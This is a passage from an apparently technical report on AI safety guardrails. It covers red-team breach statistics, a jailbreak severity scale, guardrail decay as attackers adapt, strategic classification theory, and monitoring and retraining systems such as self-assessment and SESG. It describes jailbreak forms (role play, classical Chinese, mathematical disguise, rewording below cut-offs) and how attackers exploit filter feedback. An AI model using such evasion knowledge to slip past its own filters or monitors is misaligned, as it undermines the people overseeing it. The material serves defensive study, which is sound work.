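In the earlier comparison of Anthropic's designs, separate input and output classifiers had 13 breaches in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. The exchange classifier's breach rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but with so few breaches, luck could account for much of the difference.

If breaches are independent and rare, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

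P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The 95% interval contains every value of λ that is reasonably compatible with the count. For two breaches, the upper end is the λ at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 7.22

The lower end, about 0.24, is the λ at which two or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by 226 gives the interval per thousand queries. The table shows the same calculation for the pair of classifiers.

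| System | Breaches | Interval for λ | Breaches per 1,000 queries | 95% interval per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 6.9 to 22.2 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |

The intervals overlap almost completely, and their upper ends are practically the same. Overlap alone doesn't prove there is no difference, so it is better to compare the two counts directly. The exchange classifier received about 25% of the queries, so if both systems were equally strong, it would have had about 3.7 of the 15 breaches on average, and two or fewer about 25% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of its breach rate to the pair's runs from about one-twentieth to about two, so it could be far stronger than the pair or up to about twice as easy to breach.

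If the true rates matched the observed rates, a test would need about 2.2 million queries per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Under the conditions of this programme, both systems probably had fewer than one breach per 31,000 queries. As a group, the later designs (the exchange classifier, the cascade and the production system) also look stronger than the original, with eight breaches in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the original, they would compare at least this favourably with it about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence, weakened by the changes in questions, rewards and guarded models between versions, and by the choice to group the systems after seeing the results.

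The calculation also overstates the precision of the data. One person may develop an attack over thousands of queries and then submit several versions of it, so breaches tend to come in clusters. Allowing for this clustering would widen all the intervals. The better reason to prefer the exchange classifier is that it was designed to fix two weaknesses that testers had already demonstrated.

### When testers find nothing

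No participant found an attack that got the production system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. There were no such breaches in 198,000 queries, so by the 3/n rule from the previous section, the upper 95% limit on their rate is about 0.015 per thousand queries, or one in 66,000.

Testers found no breaches in 1,736 hours, which is compatible with an average of one breach every 580 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 580 hours in about a week and a half. The test is good evidence that a lone amateur would probably fail, but it doesn't rule out success by a small, well-funded team.

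Even this limit holds only if future attackers resemble the testers. The outside experts broke the cascade, which the paid participants had failed to do. The original participants might never have found the problem, even with more hours, so a developer gains more from recruiting people with different skills than from extending the same test.

A report of "no breach" should state how many people tried, for how long, with what tools and rewards, and what would have counted as a breach. Someone else can check a claim such as "resisted 1,700 hours of paid attempts to get eight questions answered", but not "cannot be jailbroken".

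### Answers that get worse under attack

An attacker who gets past a guardrail may still get a poor answer, because the model has to handle the disguise as well as the question. In Cunningham and colleagues' science test, two attacks cut the model's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% respectively. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second with about half.

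An unreliable model may be useless, or even a hindrance, to someone who can't recognise a wrong answer. The loss of accuracy is especially damaging in long tasks. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten steps of a procedure right is about 5% when each answer is right 74.2% of the time, but below 0.1% when each is right 49% of the time.

A developer can't count on this protection, because a different attack may impair the model less. UK AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extract prohibited information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. An attacker can also use the unimpaired model for the harmless parts of a project and use the jailbreak only for the few questions that need it.

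The science test is a stand-in, since its questions are harmless and multiple-choice. Red-team grading uses realistic harmful questions, but a language model grades the answers, mainly by checking whether they contain the expected details. A developer should therefore have specialists check the accuracy of the answers from a sample of successful attacks, and should still fix a breach even if the answers turn out to be poor.

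### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A count of breaches gives the same weight to an attack that saves an expert weeks of work as to one that yields only textbook information. In mid-2026 Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale for rating individual cybersecurity jailbreaks. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level.

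| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Nothing they couldn't already do | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | A lot of effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
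| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first and third axes concern different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak might produce results that impress a professional hacker but take great skill with language models to use. It would then score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

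If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessment ends at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the initial level, for example if there is no quick repair or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model finds the flaw today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing. The jailbreak would have received a higher rating for essentially the same output in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw.

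This is a sensible way to measure added harm, but it can underrate jailbreaks reported by careful researchers, who may demonstrate a technique on an old, harmless flaw to avoid exposing a new one. Judged by that output alone, the technique would score CJS-0, even if it could also find unknown flaws. The assessor needs to test what else the technique can do before settling on that score.

### Developers grading their own failures

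The scale leaves the developer with a lot of discretion. The rule against lowering a level applies only once someone has scored the axes, and a developer that wants a low level can argue that other tools already do the same thing. When Anthropic assessed a June 2026 report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards, it tested what less capable models could do. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another case that month, in which the company said a hacker's claimed jailbreak was not a real one. Anthropic was judging its own product in both cases, though it may have been right.

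Outside testers describe the same problem more generally. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Drawing on this experience, Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers listen to reports but contest how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. The conflict of interest extends to breach counts, since Anthropic also chose the eight questions, the pass mark and the grading method for its own red-teaming.

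One reply is that a published scale makes self-grading easier to challenge. A researcher can dispute a particular score with evidence, such as a test showing that no other available model can do the task, rather than only arguing with the company about whether a jailbreak is "serious". Anthropic calls the scale an early draft, is developing it with outside partners and has asked for criticism.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks similar to those used for software flaws, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with two decades of experience in scoring software flaws, including the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A common standard would stop each company from inventing its own definition of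 a critical failure, but the assessor would still not be independent, because the Forum represents the companies whose failures it would rate.

Independent testing answers the objection more directly. UK AISI and FAR.AI both tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and Fable 5 was one of the two models that held up under attack in FAR.AI's comparison, so the evidence for its safeguards doesn't come only from Anthropic. Both testers still depend on developers for some access, and FAR.AI works with many of the companies it ranks. An outside assessor could score each serious jailbreak before seeing the developer's score, and the developer could publish both scores, with the reasons for any difference, once the details are safe to release.

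## Why a guardrail left unchanged gets worse

A guardrail can pass every test at launch and still make more errors a few months later, even if nobody has changed its classifier or threshold. This happens because the exchanges it checks change over time. The table lists four causes.

| Cause | Main effect | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find new methods | More misses | Ten months of dated attacks, partly simulated |
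| Ordinary users change what they ask and how they phrase it | More false alarms, or fewer if blocked users leave | Studies of other decision rules, and individual cases |
| The developer changes the guarded model | More errors of both kinds | Comparisons between inputs and models, and a simulation |
| The policy or the world changes | Verdicts that were correct become errors | Documented changes |

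Only the evidence on attackers measures error rates over time. The evidence on the other causes shows that they can make a guardrail worse, but not how quickly.

### New attacks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged for the next nine months. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A version they retrained every week missed 0.3% over the whole period.

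A guardrail under direct attack could decay faster than this. Piet and colleagues assume that the attackers didn't know about the detector, so their study measures how attacks change in general, not in response to one guardrail. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the study are simulated uses of 76 methods from a website where people voted for the jailbreaks that worked. The researchers sampled ten a day, favouring methods that were popular or gaining votes. The methods changed partly because chatbot developers kept training their models to resist the old ones.

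The changes were also gradual, and a completely new kind of attack could cause a sudden drop in detection. When the researchers tried two automated attacks that were not in their data, even the detector retrained weekly caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers.

### Changes in what users ask

Ordinary people also adapt to automated decisions, though less precisely than attackers do. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which people earned a reward if an app guessed that they had a high income. Participants who could see the app's formula tended to change their data in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who couldn't see it often changed their data in the wrong direction.

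A user whose harmless request is blocked can't see the formula either. They might add that the question is for research, which could raise the score if attackers often make the same claim. Other users leave, as Hugging Face and the software developer in the earlier examples did when they switched to open-weight models because safeguards stopped their work.

Requests can also change for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. A disease outbreak, for example, could bring thousands of harmless questions about a pathogen that appeared in the training data mainly in harmful requests.

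### Changes in the guarded model

A new version of the guarded model may accept much longer inputs, and Kramár and colleagues found that a probe trained on short prompts can miss most attacks in long ones. If the model starts to work as an agent, the guardrail also has to classify files, search results and commands. A new writing style can also affect the guardrail's accuracy, since WildGuard's confidence scores were much less reliable on some models' responses than on others'.

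New abilities can also make an old request more dangerous, for example once the model can find software flaws that other tools miss.

Activation probes are especially vulnerable because retraining the guarded model changes the activations they take as input. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by adding noise to a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text, without retraining the classifiers that used them to detect toxic comments. At a noise level of about 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing, and 72% of the wrong classifications had a confidence above 80%.

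The paper describes this as a tiny shift that turns each embedding by about 1°. But its formula for random noise adds 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions. The total is 0.02 × √896, or about 60% of the embedding's length, which would turn it by about 31°. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently. The experiment shows that a probe can fail while its confidence scores remain high, but it doesn't show how often real updates cause this. Developers should still retest a probe, and probably retrain it, whenever they change the guarded model.

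### Changes in the policy and the world

A guardrail's verdict can become wrong when the rules change, even if the text and the model stay the same. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules for Fable 5, the new rules allowed many questions that the old classifier was meant to flag. Judged by those rules, the old classifier had far more false alarms, although its scores were identical.

Events can also change the correct label for a prompt. Help with finding the Log4Shell flaw, for example, is far less dangerous now than it was in December 2021. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label never changes, so their measurements leave out this cause of a guardrail getting worse.

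### Classification as a game

Spammers rewrite their emails to get past filters. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that standard methods for handling drift don't account for this, because they assume that the data change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. They described the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary, who changes a harmful input only if getting it past the classifier gains more than the change loses. A spammer, for instance, won't change an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

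Their experiment used 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. The adversary could either add up to 20 words to each spam email or replace up to 20 with synonyms. The researchers compared an ordinary filter with one that took the adversary's best strategy into account.

| Filter | Spam | Spam missed | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Words added | 481 | 2 |
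| Adversary-aware | Words added | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam defeated the ordinary filter completely, while the adversary-aware filter did about as well as on unchanged spam. But each side had information about the other's costs and options, and the filter was designed for the exact kind of change it faced. A guardrail developer rarely has that information.

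Dalvi and colleagues also let the adversary and the filter take turns adapting to each other. The adversary added words that the filter associated with legitimate email. After retraining, the filter associated those words with spam, so the adversary stopped using them. After the next retraining, the filter associated them with legitimate email again, and its performance kept alternating between two levels.

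In that game only spammers change their inputs, but in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) everyone can. One player, Jury, publishes a classification rule, and the other, Contestant, can spend resources to change an input before Jury classifies it. The paper's example is a school that favours applicants from homes with many books. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books, and the number of books no longer predicts much.

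A developer can do better by anticipating that people will reword their requests. Suppose a guardrail blocks requests with a harm score above 6, and people will reword a request enough to lower its score by almost 2 points. Requests that originally scored up to almost 8 will then get through. If the developer lowers the cut-off to 4, only requests that originally scored below 6 can get through, which restores the intended limit. But people whose harmless requests score between 4 and 6 now have to reword them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this kind of extra effort by legitimate users a social burden, and shows that it can fall more heavily on some groups than others.

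Hardt and colleagues show how to learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently when costs have a simple structure, such as the price of the extra books. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the optimal rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method that always works probably doesn't exist. They also warn against relying on secrecy, because rules leak and outsiders can learn them by watching what gets accepted.

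Attackers have to put effort into developing a disguise that gets a request past a guardrail, and the disguise may make the answer worse. These drawbacks can shrink suddenly when someone publishes a universal jailbreak.

### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a more general theory that includes strategic classification as a special case. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it is about. Fraud detection is one of the paper's examples, because fraudsters adapt to the system in place.

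Write θ for the settings of the deployed rule and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears when that rule is in use. For a guardrail, D(θ) would describe the exchanges people have while a particular version is running, along with their correct labels. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every θ. Repeated retraining means collecting data under the current rule and then choosing the rule that fits those data best:

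next θ = the rule with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

A rule is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule again. Whether retraining reaches a stable rule depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data change when the rule changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A high value means the data point clearly to one best rule.
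- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if two versions of a rule are a certain distance apart, retraining both leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart. Repeated retraining therefore settles on a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β

For example, suppose θ is the weight a guardrail gives to a phrase that attackers often use. The phrase predicts harm with a strength of 3 when the guardrail ignores it. Attackers use the phrase less as its weight rises, so its strength becomes 3 − εθ. With the loss ½(strength − θ)², γ and β both equal 1, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Each retraining sets the weight to the phrase's strength in the latest data.

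| ε | Weight after each retraining, starting from 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.88, … | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | 3, 0, 3, 0, … | Alternates forever |
| 1.2 | 3, −0.6, 3.72, −1.46, … | Swings further each time |

A stable rule isn't necessarily the best one, since another rule might produce data that are easier to classify. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable rule is close to the best one if the loss is strongly convex, the data are not very sensitive to the rule, and small changes in the data have a limited effect on the loss.

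### Why a guardrail may not meet the condition

A small change in a cut-off can greatly change what attackers do. Jagadeesan and colleagues study a simple case in which some people know the rule exactly and make the change that takes the least effort to get them accepted, while others never change anything. They prove that, however small either group is, no cut-off is stable and retraining alternates between two.

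Attackers who can reword their requests do so until they score just below the guardrail's cut-off for blocking. The requests left just above it come from people who never reword. If most of those requests are harmless, retraining raises the cut-off to let them through. This also lets more harmful requests through, so the next retraining lowers it again.

Stable cut-offs exist again if people respond imprecisely, as they did in Kenya. Ordinary users and casual attackers are probably imprecise enough for this to help. Automated tools that try many versions of an attack and keep the working one that takes the least effort are more like the perfectly informed people in the proof.

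The original theorem also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have, so it doesn't cover most safety classifiers. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without that assumption, but it needs a different limit on how much the data can change in response to the model.

The theory also assumes that the same rule produces the same data whenever a developer deploys it. But attackers remember and share what they learn, so a developer who brought back last year's guardrail would face different attacks. The assumption also fails when the guarded model, the policy or world events change.

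Retraining can still work when the condition isn't met, but it's no longer guaranteed to. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, a version of retraining that makes one small adjustment at a time converged at low sensitivities, even though none of the settings met its theoretical limit. Weekly retraining also worked well for Piet and colleagues, but their attackers weren't responding to the detector.

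### When the guarded model learns from its filter

The guarded model can also adapt to a guardrail if its developer uses the guardrail's verdicts in training. Developers commonly train a model to produce fewer outputs that a filter would block. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this often pushes outputs to just below the score at which the filter blocks them.

Filters are wrong most often on outputs that score near the cut-off. Suppose a filter is well calibrated and blocks outputs that score above 0.5. It lets through every output that scores 0.45, although 45% of them are harmful, and blocks every output that scores 0.55, although 45% of them are harmless. At scores of 0.05 and 0.95, only 5% of its decisions are wrong.

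Ball and Haupt prove a more general version, in which showing an output never becomes more valuable as its harm score rises, and blocking it never becomes less valuable. The two choices are equally good at the best cut-off, so the better choice is worth least there.

If the developer retrains the filter on the new outputs, its cut-off may divide texts differently, and the next round of model training can push outputs towards the new boundary. The model and the filter would keep changing each other, as the spammer and the spam filter did.

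The proposed remedy, Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for staying away from the cut-off in either direction:

reward = helpfulness + |harm score − 0.5|

The researchers trained four models this way with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated the outputs of the whole system, including the filter's refusals, for helpfulness (1 to 4) and harmfulness (0 to 3).

| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
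|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model. Helpfulness changed little, apart from a modest improvement in the smallest model. However, the helpfulness results depend on the judge. In a variant that rewarded only distance from the cut-off, GPT-4.1 rated the three larger models as slightly more helpful than before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash found an improvement only in the largest. The smallest model learned to refuse almost everything in this variant.

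Another variant rewarded clearly harmful answers to unsafe prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models because the filter still missed some. The main version also rewards high harm scores, so a developer who uses it should check what the model produces without the filter.

Ball and Haupt argue that training a model to avoid the filter pushes its outputs towards the cut-off, but their experiments don't show this. The experiments compare Boundary Guidance only with the original models, not with models trained this way. Ball and Haupt also leave open what happens if the developer later replaces the filter.

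### Why decay can go unseen

A missed exchange looks the same in the logs as any other allowed exchange. In the earlier base-rate example, the guardrail produced about 5,095 flags, of which 95 were correct. If its recall fell from 95% to 70%, it would produce about 5,070 flags. That drop of 25 could easily be chance, since a count of that size typically varies by about 70 from one period to the next.

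Checking unflagged exchanges at random wouldn't help much either. The guardrail would now miss 30 prohibited exchanges in 10 million, so a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 3% chance of including one.

Over-blocking can appear to fall when the people it affects leave. Suppose security engineers account for 4,000 of a guardrail's 5,000 false alarms, and half of them switch to another product. The false-positive rate falls from 0.05% to 0.03%, although the guardrail treats every remaining request as before.

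A fixed benchmark can't reveal that a guardrail is getting worse, because an unchanged guardrail gets the same score on the same prompts every time. That score may also be a poor guide to how the guardrail performs on other kinds of conversation. The guardrail rules built in *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) had an F1 score of 91% on new conversations from the domain they were designed for, but 86% on conversations about ethics.

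Average confidence is also a weak warning sign. In the embedding experiment, it fell only from 85% to 73% while accuracy fell to about 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Piet and colleagues found that their fixed detector's lowest confidence on jailbreaks declined gradually, but they could calculate this only because they already knew which prompts were jailbreaks. To notice decay, a developer needs newly labelled examples of current attacks and harmless requests, including some the guardrail did not flag.

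## Updating a guardrail in service

To keep a guardrail from getting worse, developers repeat a cycle. They find exchanges it got wrong, confirm the errors, turn them into training examples or rules, change the guardrail, check that the change hasn't caused new errors and put the new version into service.

An early study, *Rapid Response* (Peng and colleagues, 2024), showed that the middle of this cycle can work with very little data. A language model wrote many variations on a single example of each new jailbreak, and the researchers trained an input classifier on them. The classifier cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold, and that of less similar ones more than 15-fold. But someone must notice an attack before the method can be used.

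### Asking the model to assess its own conversations

Anthropic looks for misses with a method it calls self-assessment, which *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced in October. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation's safety. The model reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether the model refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

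The model that wrote the answer has already processed the conversation, and its intermediate results are still in memory, so an assessment needs only the instruction and a few tokens of output. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, reports that the extra compute for the assessment is under 2%. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

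On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, not with people. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, also wrote the examples used to train Claude to assess itself, so Claude may miss any harm that Mythos misses.

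The method depends heavily on the model's ability. 凤凰网 reports that the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. It also reports that recall on cyberattacks or fraud hardly fell when Anthropic removed all examples of that harm from the training data. This matters for updating because developers need to find harms that nobody has labelled yet.

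### Why a 1% false-positive rate suits review but not blocking

In the earlier base-rate example, 100 of 10 million exchanges are prohibited. A check with 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 78 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless exchanges. If every flag blocked an answer, a user with 200 harmless exchanges in a session would have an 87% chance of at least one interruption, assuming independent errors. Review after the fact interrupts nobody. (Anthropic's usage policy covers many more harms than this example, so a larger share of real flags should be correct.)

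Reviewers also don't have to read every flag. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. An account with 100 harmless conversations a day would average one false flag a day and have about a 0.3% chance of five or more, again assuming independent errors. If 20 of the 100 conversations were harmful, the account would have about 16 flags. A security company's harmless work could also raise many flags, so a person still has to check before acting against an account.

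Blocking would also help attackers, because they could see which attempts failed and change them. In a test that 凤凰网 describes, blocking attacks with self-assessment cut their success rate only from 79% to 54%. When self-assessment runs in the background, attackers get no such feedback, but they do get the harmful answer. Self-assessment therefore can't replace a blocking classifier, though its findings can help improve one.

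Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. 凤凰网 gives the example of one customer with more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

Grouping flags by customer is harder when the customer doesn't let Anthropic keep its data. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that the system for these customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

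Developers also need to make sure that their classifiers run on all the traffic they are meant to cover, because retraining can't help where a classifier isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors' conversations for 11 months, until April 2026.

### Two triggers for an update

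The most complete published account of the cycle comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a guardrail to businesses such as banks. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by the company's researchers and academic colleagues, describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), a set of AI agents that has produced most of the guardrail's updates since April 2026.

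A new jailbreak technique, which disguises a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, is one reason to update a guardrail. Sangfor's blue team, the staff who defend its products, collects such techniques from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. The team gives SESG a description of each technique and at least 30 examples.

The other trigger is a kind of harm that the guardrail has never learned, often in ordinary language. Customers report most of these. A bank might notice, for example, that the guardrail allows requests for gambling advice. SESG also searches for them by giving each exchange a novelty score:

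novelty(x) = average of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))] over the 10 training examples x′ nearest to x

Here φ(x) is the exchange's embedding, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. An exchange with an average similarity of 0.9 to its ten nearest neighbours has a novelty of 0.1, and one with an average of 0.5 has a novelty of 0.5.

SESG scores each training example against the rest of the training data and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. About 1% of live traffic, or 100,000 exchanges in 10 million, would therefore exceed the threshold even if the traffic looked exactly like the training data. To reduce this number, SESG groups similar exchanges and sends the blue team only groups with at least 30 members. The team then decides whether each group is a new harm, a harmless new topic or noise. People have to make this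 decision because the score measures only how unfamiliar an exchange is.

### Making examples that target the guardrail's errors

For each confirmed failure, SESG has three language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. If the failure is a jailbreak technique, SESG works out how the technique changes a text and applies the same changes to plain requests that are already labelled. It changes harmless requests too, so the guardrail can't treat the unusual form as proof of harm.

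If the failure is a new kind of harm, every harmless example is a hard negative on the same topic. In Sangfor's category of dangerous safety advice, a harmful example tells people to switch on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas, while a harmless one tells them to open the windows and leave.

After checking the labels, SESG runs the deployed guardrail eight times on each example. An example is hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones:

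easy examples kept = ρ × number of hard examples with the same label

ρ is 0.5 for the label the guardrail handles better and 0.25 for the other. The deployed guardrail tended to miss gambling requests, so ρ would be 0.25 for harmful examples and 0.5 for harmless ones. The published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. SESG would then add about 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740. Most of the training data still concerns the guardrail's main weakness, but the extra harmless examples help to stop it from overcorrecting.

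Ming and colleagues compared this mix with several alternatives on two threats. The original guardrail missed most gambling requests and blocked most harmless role-play requests.

| Training data | Gambling: harmful missed | Gambling: harmless flagged | Role play: harmful missed | Role play: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 57.4% | 17.8% | 2.6% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 examples | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
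| Hard examples only | 10.1% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| SESG's mix with the two rates swapped | 3.4% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| SESG's mix | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

Leaving out the easy examples clearly made the guardrail worse. Swapping the rates made it flag 32 of 399 harmless gambling cases instead of six, but made much less difference for role play. Using all 4,000 examples worked about as well as SESG's mix, so the main benefit of rebalancing is that it shrinks the training set, by 31% for gambling and 44% for role play. The saving grows with each update because SESG also trains on the data from all previous rounds.

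### Deciding whether to deploy

SESG tests each retrained guardrail and chooses the next step from its F1 scores:

- If the score on the new threat is below 90%, SESG generates new data.
- If it is at least 95% and no earlier threat has lost more than five points, SESG approves the guardrail for release.
- In all other cases, SESG adds a stage of reinforcement learning on all the accumulated data, with a heavier penalty for misses than for false alarms, and tests the guardrail again.

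After a second failure, the blue team takes over.

Two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed the extra stage. It raised F1 from 92.65% to 96.65% on requests rewritten in classical Chinese, and from 93.46% to 98.44% on role play. In the role-play round, scores also rose on every threat the guardrail had already learned. But they fell from 73.19% to 68.67% on requests disguised as mathematics, which it had not yet learned. More training on known attacks may have made the guardrail slightly worse at handling an unknown one.

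### How much faster and better the updates were

An update takes about 16 hours, including about two hours of human work. Generating the data takes five hours, checking and rebalancing it takes three, and training takes six. The reinforcement learning stage adds about eight hours, for a total of 24. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the blue team could handle at most three or four threats a month.

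From April to June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without the blue team having to take over, although people confirmed every trigger. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages, and the update failed twice.

The table shows F1 scores for the six threats. AdaptiveGuard, a 2025 system, treats prompts that look unlike its training data as possible jailbreaks, then fine-tunes the deployed guardrail on them.

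| Threat | Original guardrail | After six SESG updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% |
| False territorial claims | 21.6% | 99.1% | 18.8% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0% | 99.2% | 70.1% |
| Gambling advice | 52.4% | 98.2% | 86.4% |
| Role play | 84.1% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0% | 97.0% | 92.5% |

The original guardrail scored low partly because Ming and colleagues built the tests from harmful requests that it had missed in service and harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged, then added harmless cases where they had too few. The updated guardrail also outscored eight open-weight guards, but some of that difference comes from policy. Sangfor's policy follows local content rules that treat a false statement about which country a city belongs to as harmful, and other guards may have no such rule.

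Three further test sets came from published attacks instead of Sangfor's traffic. F1 scores on these were 92% to 97%, which correspond to recall of 86% to 94%. F1 overstates the guardrail's performance here because the sets contain no harmless cases, so precision is automatically 100%. After the updates, the guardrail still missed about one in seven of the attacks that used symbolic logic, down from nearly half.

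### Adding memory to a fixed guardrail

Some developers can't retrain their guardrail for every new failure, and others need different rules for each customer. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) propose leaving the classifier unchanged and giving it a memory of rules learned from users' reports. Their system is for AI agents that handle private data and use tools, where the right decision often depends on a company's own rules.

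When a user reports a mistake, LiSA uses a language model to turn the report into a broad rule. For example, a rule might say that even people in confidential jobs may share public information. If similar reports call for opposite decisions, LiSA also writes narrower rules, such as one that lets coworkers share information for routine planning, but not a client's insurance details unless they need them. For each new request, LiSA finds the most relevant rules and gives them to a language model, which makes the decision. If LiSA finds no usable rule, the original guardrail decides.

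A broad rule with one supporting report and none against it has been right 100% of the time, but that is very weak evidence. LiSA therefore calculates a cautious estimate of how often the rule will be right. If s reports support the rule and c contradict it, then

confidence = lower δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

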